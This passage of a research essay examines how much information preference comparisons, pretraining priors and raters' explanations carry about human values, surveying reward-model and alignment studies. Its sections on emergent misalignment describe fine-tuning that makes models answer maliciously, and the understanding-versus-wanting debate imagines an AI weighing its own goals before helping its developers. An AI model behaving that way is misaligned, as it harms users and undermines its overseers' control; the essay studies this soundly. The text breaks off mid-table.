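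The 1% threshold matters even more for the argument about human values. It removed 209 of the 230 categories because each appeared in fewer than about 183 of the 18,319 conversations. If one conversation in a thousand involved a risk of poisoning, about 18 would, and the threshold would remove a category for that risk however strongly raters felt about it.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher threshold, dropping any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data. Its method reverses constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers according to written principles, by deriving principles from judgements. A language model suggests rules that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and tests how well each helps a language model reproduce the raters'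 choices. The best five or so become the constitution.

On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests to chatbots, the researchers derived five principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the raters 68.5% of the time with the principles and 72.6% without them, so the principles made its judgments match the raters' less often. When the researchers reversed every label, the principles raised agreement from 26.9% to 66.4%.

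A single bit that reverses GPT-4o's usual choice would do better than the five sentences, since the reversed choices agree with the reversed labels 72.3% of the time. The test shows that a short text can redirect a model that already makes sensible judgements, but it doesn't measure how many dimensions those judgements have.

Findeis and colleagues chose five principles for their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, after tests on artificial data with three known rules, where adding more than five brought little improvement. The number therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions a preference dataset contains. They also stress that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and that a few principles are a "lossy" summary. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their own method and from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their own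 50 features, 43 made a statistically significant contribution to predicting choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

### Compact values or narrow data?

Low counts could mean that human values have few dimensions. They could also mean that answers in these datasets differ in only a few common ways, and that rarer differences fall below the threshold.

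The best evidence for compact values is that Movva and colleagues tried predicting preferences with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features, and the larger numbers did not improve AUC. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an abstract describing the same approach on six datasets, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal that embeddings can predict. The 93% on LMArena is also notable because visitors to that site ask whatever they like.

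Differences between people may have only a few dimensions too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) models each PRISM user as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, and using more than six brings diminishing returns. However, the researchers had only 40 samples from each user. Each extra function adds another weight to estimate, so the diminishing returns may be partly due to too little data per person.

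Other results depend heavily on how many criteria the researchers allow. *PReMISE* (2026) compares methods that turn preference data or task descriptions into lists of written criteria. Two methods with four criteria apiece have effective dimensionalities of 3 and 4, while the paper's own method, with 20 criteria, has one of 15. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers data with images as well as text, accuracy is 69.8% with one criterion, 70.2% with five, 72.1% with ten and 74.4% with twenty, so a test that stopped at five would have suggested that one criterion was almost enough.

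Even the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied contain more variety than a list of 32 features can capture. For Community Alignment, a list of 32 features includes 24 distinct ones, but a list of 128 includes 72, so the answers differ in at least 72 ways that a reader could describe. Most features are also specific to one dataset, so a combined list for all seven datasets would be longer than any single dataset's list.

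If the missing features were rare, they would barely affect AUC. If an attribute mattered in one pair out of a thousand and decided the choice whenever it did, learning it perfectly would raise AUC by about 0.001, too little to notice in these experiments. Longer lists of attributes may therefore not noticeably improve prediction, even when they include attributes that people care about a lot.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the data are too narrow. Using 60 everyday prompts, they asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that expressed different values. They looked mainly at two dimensions from international surveys, one running from traditional and religious to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. Almost all the English answers from 21 language models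 fell at the secular and self-expressive end, but only 41% of the people's preference scores fell in that range.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn these preferences from PRISM's prompts and answers. They replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Even though every label was based on the same value, ordinary training methods barely shifted the model towards it. When the researchers kept the prompts but generated four deliberately diverse answers to each, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model, up from about half.

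This isolates the effect of the answers, because the prompts and the labelling rule stayed the same. It also shows that two of the best-known differences in human values can be nearly invisible in a dataset designed to study values. I therefore think narrow data is the better explanation for much of the low count, although everyday preferences about chatbot answers may well have fairly few dimensions. A few dozen features seem enough to describe most of what commonly decides a vote, but that number is not a useful upper limit on how many things people value.

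### What the features miss

Movva and colleagues' features also leave out about a third of the signal that the reward model finds. Most of that loss occurs before the autoencoder reduces the full embedding to 32 features. As the table shows, the full embedding achieves on average only 77% of the reward model's gain over chance, and the reduction lowers that by about another 10 percentage points.

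Some of the gap between the embedding and the reward model probably comes from the prompt. The features describe only the two answers, but whether a refusal is good depends on whether the user asked for a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. In HH-RLHF, where the gap is widest, letting the effect of an answer depend on the prompt raises the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model reaches 0.789, so this simple adjustment closes about a fifth of the gap.

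The features may also miss factual correctness. Two medical answers can have nearly the same embedding even if one gives ten times the right dose. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their averages therefore don't measure how well 32 features would do on those questions, and some factual disagreements probably remain in the questions they kept. The reward model may also combine attributes in ways that a weighted sum can't, for example by rewarding a joke in a casual answer and penalizing it in a serious one.

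Some or all of the missing third may reflect accidental patterns in a dataset rather than values. A reward model can gain accuracy from such patterns too, such as phrases typical of whichever chatbot won most often.

The reward model also misses some of what influenced the raters. On Community Alignment, the version with 3 billion parameters correctly predicts 68.6% of choices, and the version with 8 billion predicts 68.7%. Much of the remainder is probably noise and disagreement between raters. But if a rater rejects an answer because it gives the wrong drug dose, and neither model can recognise the error, that choice also looks like noise.

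## Can pretraining supply what comparisons leave out?

A reward model that already knew the correct dose could learn something from that rater's choice. Reward models start with a lot of knowledge because developers build them from language models that have gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Comparisons therefore don't have to teach the model what a dose is or why people worry about overdoses. They may only have to show which of the things the model already understands should affect the score.

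### The value of a good prior

A learner's prior is what it assumes about the reward before it sees any comparison. If the prior gives the right target a probability of q, the learner needs

$$-\log_2 q$$

bits to single that target out. Suppose a model has a million ready-made concepts, all equally likely to be the target, and one of them is a good concept of human values. Picking it out takes 20 bits. At the earlier estimates of 0.16 to 0.36 bits per label, that is between 56 and 125 labels, as long as the remaining candidates disagree often enough to keep each label informative.

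A learner that has to build the concept from nothing needs vastly more: 800 million bits, on the earlier low estimate.

Real models probably fall in between. They may have concepts for honesty, health and brevity, but no single concept that combines them with the right weights. In the earlier example, choosing 100 attributes from a dictionary of a million took about 1,470 bits. If pretraining has already narrowed the plausible attributes to a thousand, the choice takes only about 460 bits, though the weights still take another 660.

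Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed because the pretraining text also contains information about people. A fair count of the bits of information about human values that a training process receives has to include that text as well as the labels.

A prior can also favour the wrong target. Bayes' rule says how a learner should weigh two candidates, T and W, after seeing a set of labels:

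$$\log_2\frac{P(T\mid \text{labels})}{P(W\mid \text{labels})} = \log_2\frac{P(T)}{P(W)} + \log_2\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid T)}{P(\text{labels}\mid W)}.$$

Suppose T is "what people value", with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, and W is "what sounds considerate", with a prior of 2⁻¹⁵, so the learner initially treats W as 32 times as likely as T. If the two concepts favour different answers in 1% of pairs, and raters choose the answer T favours 84% of the time, a label on one of those pairs moves the odds towards T by about 1.6 bits on average. (This can exceed the ceiling of one bit per label because the ceiling applies to what the learner expects to learn, and these labels often differ from the ones it predicts.) About 300 random labels are enough to make the two concepts equally likely. If the dataset contains no pair on which they differ, W stays 32 times as likely, however many labels the developer collects.

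"What raters approve of" is even harder to rule out as an explanation of the labels. It predicts them as well as "what people value" does when raters judge correctly, and better when raters overlook an error, so more labels of the same kind would push the learner towards it.

### How short can the instructions be?

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. This definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity to tasks where an approximate answer is good enough.

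The researchers looked for short programs and counted their bits. Some programs contained a prompt, some a small set of extra weights, and others training examples. They used the model to compress the examples, so text that the model could already predict added very few bits.

On a test of school mathematics, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The effect of pretraining is clearest in the smaller Olmo3-7B, which the researchers could raise to at most 67.6% after pretraining, but only 1.1% when they started from random weights.

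If values were like school mathematics, 4,358 bits would correspond to 12,000 to 27,000 labels, which is within the size of existing datasets. But following instructions is probably the most relevant of the three tasks, and the best scores on it took programs of slightly more than 10 million bits. That would correspond to at least 28 million labels, more than any of the human datasets described earlier contains. Both bit counts are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

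The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used full training datasets in their search but counted only the final program. A developer might similarly need a lot of data to find a short instruction that makes a model judge answers well. Also, none of the tasks measures whether a model weighs honesty against kindness as people do.

### What a preference for simplicity can't settle

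When people make mistakes, a learner cannot do without a detailed prior just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and oversights. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour π, and has to find a pair for which

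$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes this equation true. Suppose a rater picks a medical answer with a wrong dose hidden in a table. The sensible explanation is that the rater wants correct doses and missed the error. But the rater might also want nothing and act purely from habit, want exactly this wrong dose on this occasion and choose perfectly, or hate the chosen answer and always pick the worst option by mistake.

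Preferring simple explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out strange ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few more lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into the explanation "this person wants to do exactly that". Strange explanations like this are therefore among the simplest available, while a realistic account of human biases is longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell what people want from what they want to avoid.

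More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. Xing's formula for inattentive raters has the same limitation. In it, the log-odds of a choice depend on attention multiplied by the difference in reward (βΔ), which stays the same if both factors change sign. Comparisons can't supply the single bit needed to tell the two versions apart, so someone has to assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

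Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Developers make a normative assumption whenever they fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the option they value more, but treats all their mistakes as random noise.

A pretrained model may have a much better prior than plain simplicity. The theorem depends on the language used to measure the length of an explanation, and Mindermann and Armstrong accept that it fails for a language with a very short code for the true explanation. A model trained on human text is a little like such a language. Novels and advice columns often describe people who want one thing and do another, and the writers usually attribute the difference to temptation, ignorance or haste. For a model that has learned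 to predict such text, "the rater missed it" is a much more natural explanation than "the rater hates correct doses". Relying on this prior means trusting what people write about each other's motives, which is also a normative assumption, though a fairly reasonable one.

### Understanding and wanting

Some people in the debate about AI risk think the main difficulty has always been using information about human values to choose how an AI behaves, rather than getting enough of that information. Almost anything people write reveals something about what they care about, and there is far more text than any dataset of comparisons could contain.

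Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models had already solved much of this problem. He illustrates the old worry with the broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person. It also stated its judgments explicitly, so a developer could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use the reply as an adequate "human value function". Barnett concludes that specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

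Yudkowsky replied in the comments that predicting what people value is different from wanting it, a distinction he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one.

Another exchange under Barnett's essay is about how many bits it takes to specify human values. If a program can call a language model and ask what is good, a very short message now points to something close to human values. A critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would lack context and be slower than the AI, whereas a language model inside the AI could draw on everything the AI knows. This is a good reply about access to knowledge, but it gives no reason to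 expect the AI to act on the answer.

A third commenter argued that whether a system learns the right goal depends on how easy that goal is to specify compared with the alternatives. A better model of the world shortens the description of human values, but it may shorten the descriptions of other goals just as much. In the earlier example, cutting 10 bits from both "what people value" and "what sounds considerate" would still leave the wrong target 32 times as likely as the right one.

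Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objected that they had confused an AI that can figure out what people want with one that cares. He imagines training an AI on a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons as von Neumann did, though it need not share his motives. It might then notice that it isn't human, and stop to work out what it wants before helping the people who built it.

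Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, which was about the order in which an AI learns things. In Pope's view, human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so AI systems should become aligned with them before becoming capable enough to destroy civilisation.

The order of learning matters, but learning a concept early doesn't guarantee that it will control decisions. Pretraining penalises false beliefs about people because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't penalise wrong goals if the predictions are still right. Developers can add training that rewards good behaviour, but the result depends on how the AI generalises to situations the training didn't cover. Both sides expect current models to behave well in ordinary use, so such behaviour is weak evidence for either. Soares compares it to noticing that squirrels don't use birth control, which is little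 evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do.

The distinction matters less for a reward model than for the policy, because a reward model only has to evaluate answers. One commenter on Barnett's essay reasons that a reward model should have all of the pretrained model's knowledge, since developers train it starting from that model. But it can also inherit the pretrained model's leanings.

### Love and freedom

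In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open-weight reward models. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers gave each reward model 27 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing, then recorded the score it assigned to each of a long list of one-word answers.

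The words came from a psychologists' dictionary of terms for agency and communion, the two dimensions described earlier. Reward models built from Llama ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than those built from Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" and "friends" higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. The Llama-based models also favored communion words, but by a smaller margin, with an average of 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

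Different comparisons can't explain every difference between reward models. One developer trained two on the same data, and the one built from Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "Love" while the one built from Llama scored "Freedom" higher.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, both after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, and before it, straight after pretraining. To find the words on which two models differ most, the researchers calculated

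$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the list. Out of some 85,000 possible answers, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

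Christian and colleagues tested whether comparisons can remove the difference by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings and data. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another. With the 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start, shrank, and then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Larger samples left smaller differences, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference on this one contrast.

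A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from both of the others even after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a striking gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used an extra penalty to preserve the language model's original abilities, and the penalty may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

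They also point out that they trained only small models, and that using one-word answers limited the kinds of question they could ask. Agency and communion are only two of many dimensions, so removing all inherited differences might take more data. The models do seem to differ on other dimensions. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about care, loyalty and purity.

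A likely reason the gap lasts so long is that few of the comparisons required raters to choose between agency and communion, so the labels carried little information about that trade-off and the models kept relying on the prior. The training method may also change a model only as much as is needed to predict the labels. A shortage of bits probably isn't the cause, since a hundred thousand labels could carry 16,000 bits or more, and setting one weight to a precision of one part in a thousand takes about ten. Even if the gap closes, that doesn't prove the comparisons have taught both models what people want, because the experiment compares reward models with each other and not with people.

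The prior matters again when developers train the policy. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)},$$

where π_base is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and k sets how much the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If both the policy and the reward model come from Gemma, a leaning towards "Love" can enter through both factors.

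The same mechanism can also help. A household robot's reward model might never be trained on a comparison about blocked vents, but if it starts from a model that connects carbon monoxide with death, it may still give a low score to a plan that blocks one. But developers can't make a reward model inherit only the leanings they approve of, and they may not notice the others, because reward models with similar benchmark scores can have different leanings.

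### Selecting a ready-made character

Emergent misalignment is further evidence that a little data can draw on a large prior. When researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation in which a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Code with hidden security holes is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant, so training on it makes the malicious character and its other behavior more likely.

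The arithmetic is the same as for choosing among concepts. Suppose the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the helpful assistant, and the malicious character is twice as likely as the assistant to write each insecure program. Ten programs then make the odds even, and twenty make them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, and the text of a program contains far more than one bit. But a security hole contains hardly any information about how to answer a question about marriage, so the model's changed answers to such questions must draw heavily on associations it already had.

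*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the prior matters. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before the narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these recordings how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning.

A small amount of good data can also have broad effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model whose earlier training aimed only at helpfulness. Fine-tuning it on safety examples about only harassment and illegal activity made it safer in many other categories, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the data. Versions trained on examples with consequentialist reasoning, which judges actions by their results, also came to agree more with consequentialist beliefs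 in general.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, none of which involved the assistant, and found that the characters' traits could still transfer to the assistant. If friendly, helpful characters in the stories have an odd habit, such as talking about crows in certain situations, the assistant can pick it up, apparently because the assistant resembles those characters.

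Selecting a character uses information efficiently, but the developer gets all of the character's traits. A developer who wants a friendly assistant that never mentions crows needs extra data to separate friendliness from mentioning crows.

The explanation is also incomplete. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked inside four models for the activity patterns that cause emergent misalignment. Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination, as the persona account predicts. But fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned. Machine-written questions and answers with the same content did, so the format or style must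 matter as well as the character.

Other researchers doubt that the result is always a coherent character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a rival theory that doesn't involve characters, in which training on one feature also affects others that the model stores close by. Even on this theory, pretraining determines which features are stored close together, so it would still determine where the effects spread.

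If so much depends on pretraining, developers could try to put better values into it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many writers may value things nobody intended, and argues for shaping its character from the start. Christian and colleagues cite an experiment by Korbak and colleagues (2023) in which incorporating human preferences during pretraining worked better than adding them later. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data, but it isn't clear how well that would work. *Story Imprinting* found that traits can pass from stories to the assistant, but if stories about villains don't reliably make a model villainous, stories about admirable AIs may not reliably improve it.

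## How much do raters' explanations add?

A reward model built on a pretrained model may already have a good concept of a correct drug dose, but it still faces the credit problem of working out whether a particular choice had anything to do with doses. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a child's fever and picks answer A, which gives the right dose, is shorter, opens with a kind sentence and uses bullet points. Any of these four differences could have decided the choice, and the label doesn't show which one did.

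If answer A is shorter than answer B and only A gives the right dose, a rater's choice of A doesn't show which difference mattered. More comparisons usually help, because in other pairs the shorter answer has the wrong dose, but they can't separate attributes that always vary together. One sentence from the rater, such as "I picked A because the dose is right", could identify the reason.

### The value of one reason

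Suppose two answers differ in 32 attributes, exactly one of them decided the choice, and the learner considers all 32 equally likely. A rater who names the decisive attribute provides log₂32 = 5 bits, in addition to at most one bit from the choice itself. At 0.16 to 0.36 bits per label, a learner would need at least 14 to 31 ordinary comparisons to get those 5 bits.

Real reasons carry less information, partly because a learner can often guess them. If the learner already assigns an 80% probability to the dose having decided the choice, and divides the rest equally among the other 31 attributes, hearing the reason adds only 1.7 bits on average. The better the learner's prior from pretraining, the less a reason adds. A rater who mentions the dose for the tenth time also tells the learner little.

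Reasons can also be vague. If "it's clearer" could refer to any of eight of the 32 attributes, it provides two bits instead of the five that naming a single attribute would. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of answers into principles with a yes/no verdict, such as "includes inline comments: no". Up to three raters had commented on each answer. Of the 1.2 million principles produced, only about 100,000 (8%) remained after the researchers dropped those that the other raters hadn't also mentioned in similar words. More than half of the remaining principles were single words, such as "clarity". The filter was deliberately strict and removed many valid reasons, so the 8% figure understates how much raters agree. Reward models trained on even these crude reasons could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched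 data.

Finally, reasons can be false. If a rater names the true attribute with probability q and otherwise names one of the other k − 1 at random, the reason provides

$$I = \log_2 k - H(q) - (1-q)\log_2(k-1)$$

bits. With k = 32 and q = 0.6, that is about 2.0 bits, still several times what a typical label carries. But the formula assumes that wrong reasons are random, which is optimistic. A rater who writes "more accurate" every time, whatever the real reason, provides no information at all, and a learner that believes this rater ends up worse off than one that ignores the comments.

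### Can people explain their own choices?

People's sincere explanations for their choices can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

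Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause someone to make it, so their explanations resemble an outside observer's guesses. If that is right, a rater's stated reason can be false, and a language model trained on human text could have predicted it without asking the rater.

Raters of chatbot answers may similarly be unaware of some influences on their choices. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last makes a stronger impression. If reading order is the cause, few raters would think to mention it. Default habits of this kind made Xing's choice frequencies so hard to interpret, and asking for reasons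 is unlikely to reveal them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested raters' explanations more directly. Fifty people compared AI-written texts, and four times each, the experimenters showed them the text they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Of these participants, 39 didn't report any of the swaps. Some justified the text they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so an explanation can retain some true information even when the rater has lost track of the choice.

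### Asking people to correct a model's guesses

Wojtowicz and colleagues address vague and predictable reasons by having a language model guess people's reasons and asking people only to correct the guesses. They call this method "weights to words".

The method starts with a collection of options, such as possible actions in moral dilemmas. For each of 100 pairs, a language model writes five reasons someone might choose each side. It then condenses the resulting 1,000 or so reasons into a short list of named attributes, ten in these experiments. For moral dilemmas the list includes moral integrity, social harmony and privacy, and for films it includes emotional depth, humour and action. The language model next judges which option in a pair has more of each attribute, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into scores for every option. Finally, a regression finds the direction in the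 options' embeddings that best predicts each attribute's scores. To model a person's preferences, the system then has to estimate only ten weights instead of 4,096.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Everyone made 20 choices, and about a third of the participants in each experiment did nothing else. The rest also saw three statements after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", about the dimensions on which the two options differed most. Some of them could keep or remove each statement, and the others could adjust it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

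The system averages this feedback into a second estimate of the person's weights, θ̄, and then looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log P(\text{choice}_t\mid\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the weights predict the choices well, the second penalizes extreme weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the feedback. The feedback therefore acts as a prior, and μ sets how strongly it influences the weights.

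The table shows the percentage-point improvement in predicting a choice from the same person's other choices. For the "tuned" columns, the researchers selected settings such as μ using data from other participants. The "as run" columns use the settings from the experiment.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, tuned | Films, as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
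| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding five-step feedback | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The largest gain came from the list of dimensions, before raters had given any explanations. Twenty choices provide at most 20 bits of information, so it helps a lot to limit the search for preferences to dimensions that are likely to matter. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. When the researchers instead used the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most, the predictions were as good as with the named dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas.

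The feedback added less than its capacity would suggest. A choice can carry one bit of information, while three keep-or-remove answers can carry up to three bits and three answers on a five-step scale almost seven. But the five-step scale produced a smaller gain on dilemmas than the keep-or-remove question did. With about 150 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The system had also inferred the statements from the choice, so people's agreement with them added little information.

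Feedback improved predictions most when people had made only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the predictions with and without feedback converged, as they should if feedback acts as a prior. Reasons are valuable when there are 20 choices per person, but a developer with a million labels has less to gain from reasons about common attributes. Reasons could still help with rare attributes, for which the developer may have only a handful of labels.

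People's approval of the results was a poor guide to accuracy. In the film experiment, keep-or-remove feedback didn't improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the summary of their taste that used it. Perhaps people like a description that reflects what they have just said about themselves. A chatbot that asks users whether it has understood them could run into the same problem.

The method also looks less complete for chatbot answers. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues produced for them covered only 6% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, compared with about 15% for the ten dimensions in each experiment. The 15 best directions of any kind would have covered about 43%. Much of the variation between answers may be irrelevant to anyone's choice, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the list misses what people care about. But the list, which includes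 conciseness, formality and sustainability, lacks accuracy and safety, so a rater who rejected an answer because of a dangerous dose would find no statement to confirm. The researchers didn't test this list on people.

### Training on reasons

An earlier study suggests how much reasons can help when they are correct. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare imaginary mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. Besides choosing a mushroom, some participants compared the features one by one and said which mattered. The learner treated any unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice, so it could swap that feature between the two mushrooms and keep the label. If a person names one feature out of six and the mushrooms differ in all of them, one comparison becomes 32.

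These 32 comparisons all rest on one person's statement, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than learning from ordinary labels did. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, which is also when naming a feature rules out the most alternatives.

However, the reasons in this study were unusually reliable. The 36 participants received a scoring rule, so they could identify the relevant features from it without insight into their own preferences. Peng and colleagues also point out that swapping features is harder in text. A developer can change a mushroom's colour without changing its weight, but can't easily make an answer less toxic without changing anything else.

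In the first large test of written reasons, training a model to produce them made it worse at judging answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters compared about 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers and justified each choice in writing. A 70-billion-parameter language model trained to write such a justification before giving its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model scored 90.0% when trained to give only the verdict. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%, and 92.7% when its training took account of whether raters found an answer slightly or much better. The best model, which also used separate helpfulness ratings, scored 94.1%.

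The researchers suggest that a model may learn the reasons for a preference more effectively on its own than from people's written explanations. They add that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed format, so other data might give a different result. The training method probably matters too, because a model that learns to reproduce an explanation has to predict every word, and most of the information in those words concerns phrasing rather than preferences.

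More recent methods use human critiques to check a model's reasoning instead of asking the model to imitate them. These methods apply to generative reward models, which write a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches the rater's. But a model that guesses will be right half the time, and training will then reinforce its argument even if the argument is bad. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the raters, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

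They therefore gave the model extra reward when it chose correctly and its main arguments resembled the human critique. A second model learned to predict this extra reward for pairs without human critiques. Accuracy rose by about 1.9 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks. (The averages printed in the paper differ by 3.2 points, but one of them covers only six benchmarks.) The model's critiques also used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and generic praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

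Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, take more detail from each critique. They train one model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, using human critiques as examples. Another model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If these numbers are m, u and e, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to q for choosing the right answer, and nothing for choosing the wrong one. If all of its attempts at a pair fail, it is told which points it missed, but not which answer is right, and tries again.

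The training data contained 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two open-weight models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the 12,000 critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
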